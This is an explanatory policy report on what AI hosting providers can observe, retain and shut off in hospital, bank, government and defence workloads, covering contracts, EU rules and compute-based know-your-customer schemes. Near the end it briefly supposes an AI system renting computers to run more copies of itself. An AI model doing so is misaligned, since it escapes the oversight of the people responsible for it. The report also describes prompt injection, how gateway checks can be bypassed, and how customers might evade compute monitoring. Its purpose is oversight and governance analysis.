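# What AI hosting providers may monitor and block in customers' health, finance, government and defence workloads

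## Who hosts an AI system and what each party can see

An AI hosting provider, or host, is a company whose computers run AI for other organisations. Some hosts rent out raw infrastructure, meaning processors, storage and networks on which the customer installs its own model. Others offer managed model platforms, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Foundry, where the host runs the models and sells their output. Model developers, the companies that train the models, often sell access to them directly too. Customers include hospitals, banks, law firms, utilities and armed forces. The type of arrangement affects what the host can see of a customer's activity and how it can stop that activity.

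A hospital might run an AI agent, which is a language model that is connected to other programs and can take several steps without a person approving each one. When a doctor asks about a patient with a kidney infection, the agent requests the patient's allergies and latest blood tests from the records system, reads the reply, and drafts a prescription for the doctor to sign.

A tool call is a text instruction that the model writes for another program. Software at the hospital carries it out, and the result goes back to the model in the next prompt. Anyone who can read the prompts and outputs can therefore also read the tool calls, and with them a good part of the patient's chart. Prompts, files, outputs and tool calls together make up the content of the workload. Metadata is the record of use without that content. It covers who holds the account, how it pays, how many requests it sent, when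 and from where, and how hard the processors worked.

Whoever drafts the contract partly decides what counts as content and what counts as metadata. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, excludes resource names and tags from the customer's content in its service terms, and advises customers to keep sensitive information out of them. If a hospital names a storage folder after a patient, the protections for content therefore don't cover that name. OpenAI classes the template of fields that a customer wants an answer to fill as "system data", which may leave the region the customer has chosen. A template with a field for HIV status reveals what the hospital is asking about, even though it contains no patient's result.

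### The same agent in four settings

Suppose the hospital rents raw machines from AWS and installs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download. The hospital stores the model as a file on its rented disks and decides what to encrypt and log. Under the industry's shared-responsibility model, which divides security duties between host and customer, the hospital is responsible for most of the agent's protection. The model's developer has no part in the operation.

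AWS sees fairly little by default. The default measurements listed in AWS's *CloudWatch metrics that are available for your instances* cover processor use, disk activity, and the number of bytes and packets sent and received, at five-minute intervals, plus the power draw of the AI chips on some machines. AWS gets no figures for memory use inside the operating system unless the customer installs a monitoring program. The more detailed load figures in AWS's *Collect NVIDIA GPU metrics* also require software inside the customer's machine.

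AWS also designed its Nitro servers so that its own staff cannot log in or read a customer's memory. When a subtle fault appears, engineers therefore cannot debug the live server and must reproduce the problem on separate hardware with the customer's help. AWS presents the design as a form of confidential computing, which is processing in protected memory that the machine's owner should be unable to read. AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the architecture. The review is decent evidence about the design, although AWS commissioned it and had the most to gain from its findings. It does not apply to hosts that build their servers differently, and the operator of an ordinary rented server may well be able to read its memory.

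The host can still shut a system down, but only crudely. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of what cloud companies could do for AI regulators, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) rated cutting off an account as highly feasible. They judged that a host could not cut off one particular model for its behaviour without observing the customer's code or data. If the hospital's agent started issuing dangerous prescriptions, AWS could stop the machine or the account, along with whatever else the hospital was running there.

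On a managed model platform, the host holds the model, and its software needs the prompt in readable form to answer it. Microsoft checks prompts and outputs for harmful material at this stage and filters the outputs. If its automated checks suggest abuse, it may put a sample in a separate store that authorised employees can read. It passes nothing to OpenAI or the other developers whose models it sells directly through Foundry. Microsoft encrypts conversation histories and uploaded files with its own keys, and a customer such as a hospital can usually add its own key.

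On Bedrock, more of this depends on a setting. A hospital can choose zero data retention, under which AWS promises not to keep prompts and outputs after the request ends. But AWS's *Data retention* makes an exception for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, the most capable models that the developer Anthropic sells to the general public. AWS keeps prompts and outputs from these models for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them. If the hospital has forbidden retention, AWS blocks its requests to these models. AWS can also suspend access to one model or to the whole platform. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it can do so if a customer doesn't answer an enquiry about suspected misuse. AWS sends these enquiries to the email address on the account, so a hospital could lose its agent if nobody reads that mailbox.

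The developer has no copy of the Bedrock log, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the same 30-day retention rule to these models on every cloud that offers them. The developer could also cut off customers indirectly, because AWS reserves the right to end a customer's agreement immediately if AWS's relationship with a technology partner ends.

If the hospital buys directly from the developer, one company holds the model and the default logs and can shut off the service. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Abuse monitoring means checking content, by software or by people, for breaches of the provider's rules. Approved customers can have their content left out of these logs, but OpenAI still keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. A hospital that has signed OpenAI's healthcare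 addendum may send patient data to the eligible parts of the service. These exclude live web search, so the agreement does not cover an agent that includes a patient's details when it searches the open web for a drug interaction.

A hospital that believes the developer is its only host may have two or three. OpenAI relies on Cloudflare, a network company, to decrypt requests to its US and European regional addresses, and developers often rent their servers from a larger cloud company.

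The last setting is an isolated government cloud, which a host operates on networks closed to the public. If the hospital is a military one, the model runs as a copy inside the closed network, and the agency and the cloud operator divide the keys and logs by contract. Anthropic told a US appeals court in April that it has no visibility and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed its model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026), a secondary account of an earlier filing, adds that updates need approval from both the government and the cloud provider. The court still held, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company might manipulate the model's design, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic's claim can be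 true and the fear still reasonable, because a developer with no access to the running copy can shape the next version before handing it over.

In the table, "host" means the company that runs the machines or the service. The entries for raw machines assume a design like Nitro.

| | Rented raw machines | Managed model platform | Developer's own service | Isolated government cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
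| Identity and billing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cloud operator: yes |
| Processor load | Yes, in outline | Yes | Yes | Cloud operator: yes |
| Network traffic | Volume only | Volume and readable requests | Volume and readable requests | Depends on the service the agency buys |
| Prompts and outputs | No | Software: yes. Staff: in stated cases | Software: yes. Staff: in stated cases | Developer: no. Cloud operator: depends on the service |
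| Tool calls | No | Yes, as text in prompts and outputs | Yes, as text in prompts and outputs | Same as for prompts |
| What it can stop | A machine or an account | A request, a model or an account | A request, a model or an account | Cloud operator: machines or service. Developer: nothing, by its own account |

### Seeing, looking, recording and intervening

Arguments about whether a host "monitors" its customers often conflate four acts: being able to see content, looking at it through software or staff, keeping a record, and intervening by refusing a request, stopping the agent or closing the account. Heim and colleagues made a similar distinction between record keeping, verification and enforcement. They insisted on separating verification from enforcement because a host may act on a police tip without having verified anything itself.

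In practice, a host may do some of these acts and not others, and often a contract determines which. AWS has agreed not to access or use a customer's content except to maintain or provide the service or to comply with the law. This promise is nearly redundant on a Nitro server, because staff have no way to get into the server, but it matters more on Bedrock. AWS describes Bedrock too as having "zero operator access", but makes exceptions for particular models and for child abuse imagery. If it can review flagged traffic from one model, it plainly has the means to review traffic on Bedrock. Whether AWS keeps a record that its employees may open depends on the terms attached to the model. If the hospital's agent runs on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps nothing, whatever the hospital's setting. If the hospital switches the agent to Fable 5.2, the same question about the same kidney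 patient goes into a 30-day record that AWS employees may open.

Those terms can also change quickly. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, AWS told customers they could use it only if they let Bedrock retain their data and share it with Anthropic, which also required human review. By November, AWS had stopped sharing content with model developers and was reviewing it itself. For a hospital's lawyers, that is a large change in who may read a patient's record.

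Providers commonly inspect content without storing it, and customers could easily miss this. Microsoft will turn off storage and human review for approved customers, but automated review of prompts and outputs may continue, and Microsoft can restrict a customer's access if that review finds severe or recurring abuse. Anthropic likewise runs its real-time classifiers on customers who have zero data retention. A hospital that buys zero retention would therefore be wrong to assume that nothing will inspect its prompts. By contrast, under one of its arrangements, OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs but excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

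A host can intervene without seeing any content. AWS may suspend a customer immediately on notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could expose AWS or others to liability, or could be fraudulent, and it may do the same over an unpaid bill. It can reach any of these conclusions from metadata or a complaint. Its service terms also oblige customers to supply information about their content when AWS reasonably wants to check compliance. The ability to request this information is probably the host's most useful power on raw machines, where it can see very little.

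### Why some sectors are different

Any business would prefer that its supplier not read its files, but sensitive sectors also have special duties of secrecy or safety. These sectors are health, finance, law, critical infrastructure, policing, intelligence and defence.

Customers owe much of the secrecy to people who never dealt with the host. The kidney patient has no contract with AWS or OpenAI and chose neither. The hospital cannot trade access to the patient's record for a better model, at least not in the way a retailer can with its sales figures. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers about its retention rule. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many work under tight rules on who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and that they wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own people. This is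 a vendor's account in a product announcement, but the obligations it describes are familiar.

Hosts can also harm customers by wrongly suspending their service. A marketing firm would lose some work, but a hospital suspended during a night shift would lose a tool its doctors may depend on, and a utility could lose an agent that helps balance a power grid. The host bears little of this loss. AWS excludes liability for unavailability apart from service credits, and it pays no credits for a period of suspension. It also tells customers not to use its healthcare product, Amazon Connect Health, by itself for clinical decisions. A hospital that follows this advice has a fallback, which reduces the harm from a wrongful suspension, but the hospital alone must arrange it.

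Even metadata can reveal state secrets, since an observer may infer from a jump in activity at one site that an operation is near. The same AWS service terms cover a tool for moving data between cloud regions of different classification levels, and they make the customer responsible for choosing the right region and for the cost of cleaning up after a mistake. A government with classified workloads may object to the host being able to see anything at all, while a hospital might accept software scanning its data as long as no outside person sees it and no record remains.

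There is still a case for hosts to monitor workloads in these sectors, because even the hospitals with the strongest reasons to shut their hosts out have a great deal to lose if nobody is watching for misuse. Someone with a stolen login could use a hospital's agent to read thousands of charts or draft opioid prescriptions. Anthropic says that some misuse it has seen involved stolen enterprise credentials, which are hard to spot without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

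It is also unclear who gets to decide. When the hospital turns on the Bedrock setting that Fable 5.2 requires, AWS treats the choice as the customer's explicit instruction to retain and review. The hospital has formally authorised the review, but Anthropic set the condition, AWS carries it out, and the hospital's only alternative is a different model unless it qualifies for an exemption. The patient had no say, and a regulator or a court may take a different view. So the question for each kind of host is which of the four acts it should perform, in which setting, and on whose authority.

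## How cloud contracts divide responsibility between host and customer

Cloud companies had a standard way of dividing security duties with their customers long before they sold AI. Under this shared-responsibility model, the host secures the cloud and the customer secures whatever it puts there. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* calls these security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud. AWS protects the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that divides one physical machine among several customers. The customer is responsible for its data, its permissions and the programs it runs.

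The division of responsibility depends on the type of service. A hospital that rents a server has to patch the operating system, configure the firewall and maintain every program it installs. If it uses one of AWS's ready-made storage or database services, AWS runs the operating system and the platform as well, but the hospital still decides how sensitive its data is, how to encrypt it and who may open it. Some duties apply to both sides. AWS patches its infrastructure while customers patch their own systems, and each trains its own staff.

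This division works well for conventional security because most failures occur clearly on one side. AWS is responsible if a thief carries a disk out of a data centre, and the hospital is responsible if an employee leaves a storage folder open to the internet. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* divides incident response the same way, with AWS handling incidents in Bedrock itself and customers handling those on their side. Language models fit this division less neatly because a model can give a wrong answer even when everything around it is secure.

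### The versions for AI

Microsoft divides an AI application into three layers. The platform layer contains the model and the machines that run it. The application layer is the program that people use, with its connections to other software and data. The usage layer is what people do with that program. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, although a provider may offer some controls as settings.

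When a hospital runs an agent on Foundry, Microsoft protects the model and filters harmful prompts and outputs. The application needs a second safety system to inspect what the application sends to the model and what passes through its plugins and data connectors. If the hospital built the agent, it must provide that system, and Microsoft suggests using one of its own products. The hospital must also control who logs in, train its staff and update its rules on acceptable use.

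Microsoft advises organisations to start with its finished products, such as Copilot, because these leave the customer with the least to do. This is sensible advice for a small clinic, but it also benefits Microsoft, which sells these products. In a separate document on AI assurance, Microsoft says it shares the "mitigation of AI risks" with its customers, which is a broader commitment than security alone. The division of responsibility again depends on the type of deployment.

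AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* lists each side's responsibilities for agents in more detail. AgentCore Runtime is a managed service that runs each user's session with an agent in its own small virtual machine. AWS keeps those machines apart, patches the core of the operating system, secures the network infrastructure and keeps the service available. The customer is responsible for the agent's code, its permissions and the commands it runs, and must defend the agent against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

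The customer has to track which session belongs to which user, because AWS does not enforce this. If a hospital's software confuses two doctors' sessions, one doctor could see information about the other's patients, and the hospital would be responsible under AWS's division of responsibility.

AWS sells tools for these duties. A customer can route traffic through a gateway that checks each tool call against a policy. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announces content screening at the same point, to catch prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data. The gateway protects only the traffic that passes through it, so a program that can reach the agent directly bypasses its checks. The customer is responsible for closing that route.

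Google Cloud's published division of responsibility for its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform is shorter and closer to the traditional model. Google secures the infrastructure and the platform. The customer controls access, secures its own applications, monitors them for incidents and reports these to Google "as necessary". The customer must also follow the laws that apply to its use, because Google regards it as the expert on the rules of its own business. Google does not specify who is responsible for the model's behaviour or for content filters.

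| | Microsoft | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Microsoft filters harmful material; nobody has the duty to catch ordinary mistakes | Customer answers for what the model generates | Not assigned |
| Content filters | Microsoft around the model; the application's builder for the rest | Customer configures them; AWS may run its own abuse checks | Not assigned |
| Agent permissions | Whoever builds and runs the application | Customer | Customer, as part of access control |
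| Logs | Not assigned separately; monitoring falls under usage | Customer turns them on and reviews them | Customer monitors its applications; Google monitors the platform |

AWS is the most direct of the three about model behaviour. It holds customers responsible for what they and their users put into Bedrock and for what comes out.

A customer could easily lack the logs it needs to investigate suspected abuse. Bedrock's logging is off by default, according to AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications*. When AWS suspects abuse, it sends the customer a report with a small sample of prompt identifiers. It expects the customer to acknowledge the report within 24 hours, then investigate and explain what it found. A hospital that had never turned logging on might be unable to tell what those prompts contained or which employee sent them. If the hospital used a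 model such as Fable 5.1, whose traffic AWS retains, AWS could have a fuller record of the hospital's activity than the hospital does.

### When every control works and a patient is harmed

Suppose the hospital now lets the agent adjust antibiotic doses and send them to the pharmacy system without a doctor's signature. A blood test shows that the kidney patient is clearing the drug slowly. The agent retrieves the result but orders a dose meant for someone with healthy kidneys. The pharmacy software accepts the dose because it is a common one, and the patient is harmed.

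Nothing on AWS's list failed. The virtual machine stayed isolated, the software was up to date and nobody injected a prompt. The gateway let the call through because the hospital's policy allowed it, and a filter for harmful language would not flag a dose. A bank could have the same problem if its agent mistook an account holder for a fraudster and froze the account a day before the rent was due. In both cases, the host and customer could have performed every security duty, and the injured person could not tell from the division of those duties who was responsible.

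The key decision was to let the agent change doses alone. *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published by AWS, separates agency (the range of actions open to an agent) from autonomy (its freedom to take them without a person). While a doctor signed each prescription, the agent was in Scope 2, where people approve every consequential action. Without the signature, it belongs in Scope 3, where an agent completes its task alone once somebody has started it. AWS recommends stronger monitoring for Scope 3 but leaves the choice of scope to the customer. Better monitoring might have helped the hospital find the wrong dose sooner, but it would not have settled whether the agent should have been allowed to change doses alone.

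AWS recommends fixed controls outside the agent that limit which tools, operations and data it can reach. The hospital could have used one to block full doses for patients with poor kidney function, which would have prevented this injury, so a defender of the shared-responsibility model could argue that the hospital configured its agent badly. But someone with clinical knowledge has to think of such a rule first, and nobody will anticipate every error. If "security" includes every clinical judgement that an agent might get wrong, it covers most of medicine, where a host has little to contribute.

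Other clauses in the contracts assign responsibility for how the AI is used. AWS requires customers to ensure that their use of AI complies with the law and with its responsible-AI policy. The licence terms in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* require a hospital that uses Anthropic's Claude models to judge whether the outputs suit its purpose and where a person should review them. Anthropic does not warrant that the outputs are accurate. The hospital therefore carries nearly all of the contractual responsibility for any dose based on those outputs.

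I think that is only partly fair.

 

The hospital should answer for choosing to remove the signature, but it did not train the model and cannot repair it. Under Microsoft's principle that duties follow tasks, if applied consistently, the developer would be responsible for a systematic dosing error and the hospital for relying on the model unsupervised. The patient signed none of these contracts, and a court may divide the blame differently.

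### Rules from the developer as well as the host

The hospital must also follow the developer's acceptable-use policy, the contract terms that limit how customers may use a service. This would have mattered in the dosing case, because Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review any AI recommendation to start, stop or adjust a patient's medication before anyone acts on it. The policy also requires the hospital to tell the patient that it used AI. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

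Similar rules cover credit and insurance decisions, but an insurer may pay a claim in full without human review where the law allows. Customers are responsible for whatever their agents do through tools. So if the hospital's agent ran on Claude, the hospital broke Anthropic's rules by letting it change doses on its own, even though every security control was working.

The terms a customer must accept depend on who sells the model. Anthropic sells Claude on Bedrock itself, so the hospital accepts Anthropic's terms as well as AWS's. An archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also requires customers to follow the cloud provider's policies. AWS sells the Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba developed, and attaches each model's public licence as additional terms. If the hospital's agent ran on Qwen, Anthropic's rule about qualified reviewers would not apply, and the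 hospital would have to look to AWS's policy and the law instead.

For some models on Foundry, Microsoft makes the developer a third-party beneficiary, so the developer can enforce contract terms against Microsoft's customers without having signed the contract. Meta, xAI and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs all have this right.

Model developers' terms vary a good deal. Customers may not use Meta's Llama models for military purposes, espionage or the nuclear industry, so a company that runs nuclear power stations would have to choose a different model on the same platform. Black Forest Labs uses the host's contract to require customers to filter or review images for unlawful content and to carry out "reasonable abuse monitoring" of their own users. A customer that reasonably suspects a user of breaking the rules must cut that user off immediately.

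Enforcement is more complicated when the host and the model's developer are different companies. AWS may check Bedrock traffic for breaches of the developer's rules as well as its own, and it says that some developers make human review by AWS staff a condition of access to their models. The developer learns much less than AWS does. A June version of AWS's terms, recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), lets AWS tell developers about a customer's use of their models as long as it leaves out the content.

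AWS's published Bedrock terms allow Anthropic to suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking Anthropic's policy. Anthropic promises only reasonable efforts to give notice and accepts no liability for the consequences. It can also require information about who the customer is and how it uses the service. A customer such as a hospital has to satisfy both companies, so the stricter reading of a rule is likely to prevail. AWS holds most of the evidence, but persuading AWS that a prompt was harmless would not necessarily satisfy Anthropic.

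Neither company is well placed to enforce the rule about qualified reviewers. AWS's software may process the tool call that changes the dose, but the hospital normally keeps the record of whether a doctor signed off on it, so reading more prompts would not solve the problem. A hospital inspector with access to those records could check compliance in an afternoon.

### Where the law overrides the contract

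A bank in the EU cannot simply accept a host's standard division of duties, because the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets rules for how financial firms buy computing services. Under DORA, which has applied since 17 January 2025, a bank remains fully responsible for its legal obligations, whatever it outsources. DORA also prescribes much of the contract, which gives the bank some power to meet those obligations.

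Every contract must state where the host will process data, how the bank can recover its data if the host becomes insolvent, and how the host will help with an incident. The rules are stricter for critical or important functions, whose disruption would seriously damage the bank's finances or services. The stricter rules would probably cover an agent that screens payments but not one that summarises meetings.

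When a bank uses a host for a critical function, the bank, its appointed auditors and its regulator must have unrestricted rights to access, inspect and audit the host. If an inspection would affect the host's other customers, as it might in a shared data centre, the parties can agree on other forms of assurance. These rights do not oblige the host to read what the bank sends to a model.

The exit rules conflict more directly with AI developers' terms. A contract for a critical function must include an adequate transition period, when the supplier keeps the service running while the bank moves elsewhere. Anthropic's standard terms on Bedrock let the company end the agreement for convenience with 30 days' notice, and suspend access sooner over a suspected breach. A bank that wanted Claude to screen its payments would probably have to negotiate better terms, possibly with both AWS, which hosts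 the model, and Anthropic, which sells it.

The largest hosts are now subject to regulatory oversight as well as contracts. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors designated 19 technology suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as critical and placed them under direct oversight. The supervisors can inspect these companies and issue recommendations to them.

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The Act has no separate role for a host, and a company that only rents out machines is normally neither provider nor deployer. If a hospital buys a finished triage agent, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. If the hospital builds its own agent on Bedrock, it is probably both provider and deployer.

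The Act's logging duties cover high-risk systems, such as those that score people's credit or triage emergency patients. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Providers must build high-risk systems to record events automatically. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. Deployers must also assign competent people to oversee the system. The hosts' security lists don't include duties of this kind, which concern how a system is used.

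A promise of zero data retention does not remove these duties. If AWS deletes everything and the hospital has left its own logging off, the hospital may have no adequate record of what its agent did. AWS's record of Fable 5.1 traffic would not be a substitute, because AWS keeps it for abuse detection and for no more than 30 days. The Act requires logs of events that help people identify risks and follow how the system operated, but not a copy of every prompt. Health-privacy and data-protection law limits how much patient information those logs may contain.

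The AI Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, including both logging duties. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as credit scoring and emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which might include the dosing agent. On that timetable, neither logging duty applies yet. The agreement has no legal force until both institutions adopt it, so a bank or hospital should confirm the final text in the EU's Official Journal before planning around the later dates.

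## What a host can learn without reading customer data

Hosts keep detailed records on their customers to send bills, catch fraud and keep the machines running. In 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed that hosts could also use these records to act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. Banks play a similar role when they check customers' identities and report suspicious payments under money-laundering law, as do airlines when they keep passenger records and refuse to board some people.

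The proposal explains in some detail what a host can work out from metadata alone. It concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, which only a few companies can afford to build. It covers raw infrastructure and mostly leaves out services that sell access to ready-made models, such as Bedrock. Hospitals, banks and ministries rent machines from the same hosts as frontier AI developers, so the explanation is relevant to them too, although the proposal was not aimed at uses such as a hospital's AI agent.

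### Four roles for the host

Each of the four roles in the proposal needs different data.

| Role | What the host does | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects buildings, machines and networks against theft of models and data | Records of who enters the building or logs in |
| Record keeper | Keeps usage records so that investigators can trace an incident to a real person or company | Names, payment details, IP addresses, machines rented, hours used |
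| Verifier | Checks who the customer is, what kind of job it is running and how much computing the job takes | The same records, plus power draw, processor use and traffic between machines |
| Enforcer | Limits or withdraws computing power | A reason to act, from its own checks or from a regulator or the police |

Most of this data already exists. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, and found that hosts often collect load and traffic figures to tune their services. Customers can falsify some records more easily than others. A customer can give a false name or hide its location, but it can hardly alter the number of processors it rented or the hours it used them, because those figures come from the host's own billing system. It can disguise its power draw and network traffic, but this usually means running its programs less efficiently, which is expensive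 on a large job.

Hosts already do much of the security work. Heim and colleagues judged ordinary cloud security good enough against opportunistic thieves, provided customers do their part, but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. That weakness would matter more to defence ministries than to small health providers such as dental practices.

The proposal treats customers' code and data as off limits. Hosts would keep most records to themselves and inform a regulator only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation or when the law required a report, as it might for a very large training run. Low-risk customers would face spot checks, and riskier ones continuous monitoring. Heim and colleagues concede that detailed processor readings, a form of metadata, could reveal something about the data a customer is working on, so hosts would have to state in their terms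 what they collect, how they store it and what they use it for.

Confidential computing is a proposed way to answer more detailed questions, such as which data a developer trained on. The protected hardware would confirm one fact about the program running inside it without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated these methods in everyday commercial use.

### From a bill to a training run

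An operation is a single calculation, usually an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A host can estimate how many operations a customer has run without looking inside the customer's machines.

Suppose a company rents 1,000 AI processors for 30 days. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second at full speed, and the company uses 40% of that capacity on average. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so the total is:

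1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,600,000 ≈ 10^24 operations

The host's billing system records the number of processors and the length of the rental, and the chip's specifications give its top speed. The host has to measure or guess only the 40% utilisation. Without either a measurement or a guess, it can assume that the processors ran at top speed throughout, which gives a ceiling of 2.6 × 10^24 operations on those machines, whatever the customer was running.

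President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. To reach that figure, the company in the example would have to run 100,000 processors for the month, or its 1,000 for more than eight years. Heim and colleagues give a similar example of about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days, and any host would notice a customer of that size.

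The host cannot tell from the bill alone whether the customer trained one large model, trained several small ones, or ran a finished model for millions of users. To tell these apart, it can look at the pattern of activity. In a large training run, tens of thousands of processors work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data with each other in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. A model that serves users creates more internet traffic because it has to receive requests and return answers.

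Under the proposal, the host asks the customer what it intends to run, compares the answer with an automated classification of the workload, and follows up where the result is uncertain. The evidence for such classifiers is encouraging but limited. In 2022 researchers used technical readings from more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT computing cluster to tell apart ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that researchers in such studies mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, and that real customers' workloads are messier. At a 5% error rate, a host that classified 10,000 jobs would get 500 wrong, which may be too many if each error means reporting an innocent company to a regulator.

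### Two customers with the same bill

The method works for large training runs because their size and pattern are unusual. It reveals much less about ordinary cloud customers, including nearly all of those in health, finance, government and defence.

Suppose a hospital rents eight processors and installs an open-weight model that sorts patients by urgency from their descriptions of their symptoms. A fraud gang rents eight identical processors and uses the same model to write messages to its intended victims. If both run at 40% of capacity for a year, each performs about 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the 2023 reporting threshold. Both workloads take in and produce short texts, and both are busier by day than by night. Their bills, power readings and traffic volumes could match almost exactly, and a classifier that correctly identified the type of model would give the same answer for both.

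The gang's traffic might differ slightly from a legitimate customer's. The gang may send many more messages than it receives, but so does a hospital that reminds patients about appointments. Confidential computing would not solve the problem either, because the gang could truthfully prove that it was running an approved model. The main difference is in what the messages say and whom they harm.

Information about the customer is more useful here than information about the workload. The gang may have paid with a stolen card, registered its company last week or logged in from four countries in one afternoon. A host can act on any of these signs without reading a message. It can also learn a good deal from business records about a customer already under suspicion, as Microsoft did when it investigated an Israeli military unit's use of its cloud. But if the gang is using a login stolen from the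 hospital, the account's name, payment history and contract are those of a real hospital. The host might still notice an unusual login location or a jump in use. If the gang avoids both, metadata will probably not expose it.

### Checking who the customer is

Banks developed know-your-customer checks to verify their clients' identities. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require companies that sell large amounts of AI computing to carry out similar checks. At the time, US cloud companies had no duty to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI processors.

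Under the scheme, the government would set a threshold in total operations. Hosts can calculate a customer's total from the processor-hours they already bill. If a customer exceeded the threshold, the host would have to verify the customer, look for signs of fraud, keep records and report the customer if it matched the government's high-risk profile. The government could then order the host to refuse service. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and revise the threshold as training methods improved.

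Much of the case rests on a comparison with export controls on chips. Once a chip has left the country, the US cannot take it back or control its use, and a buyer can combine many small shipments into a large cluster. A cloud company can see how much computing each customer uses and can cut off a customer's access at any time. Egan and Heim therefore opposed banning all Chinese customers from using advanced chips through the cloud. They expected a ban to cost US companies business while China built its own capacity or found access elsewhere.

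An AI system might one day try to rent computers for itself, for example to run more copies of its own program. A host would make this harder by requiring a legitimate legal entity behind every large account.

The scheme covers the development of models, and Egan and Heim left the computing used to run finished models to a later policy. It would therefore not apply to the hospital or the gang in the example, which are too small and are not training models. A government could extend identity checks to small customers, but thorough checks do not scale easily. Banks may commission intelligence reports on the ultimate owners of their riskiest corporate clients. A host could do this for a few dozen frontier developers, but hardly for every clinic with a cloud account. Forged documents are also a growing problem. Heim and colleagues noted that by 2024 websites were already offering images of fake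 identity documents, which the sites said were made by neural networks.

### Whether 10^26 operations is still the right threshold

Both proposals assume that dangerous abilities will tend to appear first in models trained with unusually large amounts of computing. A threshold of 10^26 operations may no longer be useful for identifying those models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than this, including some that advanced the frontier.

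backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. The post adds that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and follow instructions, so the company had not reached a low number by leaving out part of the work. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions and that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. If so, the threshold would still have caught the models that regulators most wanted to know about, although several capable ones would have passed beneath it.

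The disclosure also weakens Heim and colleagues' argument that it would be impractical for a developer to stay below a threshold by splitting one training run among several hosts. They reasoned that each new generation of models needed roughly ten times the computing of the last, so a developer would have to find more than ten suitable hosts and avoid detection at all of them. But a developer that can build a leading model with fewer than 10^26 operations does not need to split the run.

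A government could lower the threshold, and both proposals call for revising it regularly. But a threshold of 10^24 operations would cover the company with 1,000 processors in the earlier example, and probably many firms and universities far from the frontier. Hosts would also have to check far more customers, and the argument that the scheme is cheap and respects privacy depends on there being few.

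Measuring a customer's total computing use seems more promising than measuring each training run. A leading lab runs many experiments besides the final training of each model, so its total use would stand out even if no single run did. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company keep a database of all its computing, recording the processor-hours, user, model and type of work for every job. They concede that the basic version would be too easy to cheat and estimate that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. However, the developer supplies the labels, and "external inference", the label for serving outside customers, would cover both a triage service and a fraud operation.

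In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), considered another measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model can compress text before the later stages of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested that labs use it to set common limits. Loss is a closer measure of a model's ability than a count of operations, but a host that rents out machines cannot calculate it from a bill and would have to rely on the developer to report it accurately.

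### US rules since 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules that would have made US cloud companies, and foreign firms reselling their services, verify the identity of every foreign customer and find out who ultimately owned it. Hosts would also have had to report foreign customers that trained very large models. The government could have made hosts restrict access for an account or even a whole country, but only where foreign customers had a record of using US infrastructure for malicious cyber activity. Heim and colleagues pointed out that nothing explicitly required a host to stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later. Domestic developers reported large training runs directly to the government, but nobody had set out how the government would check those reports.

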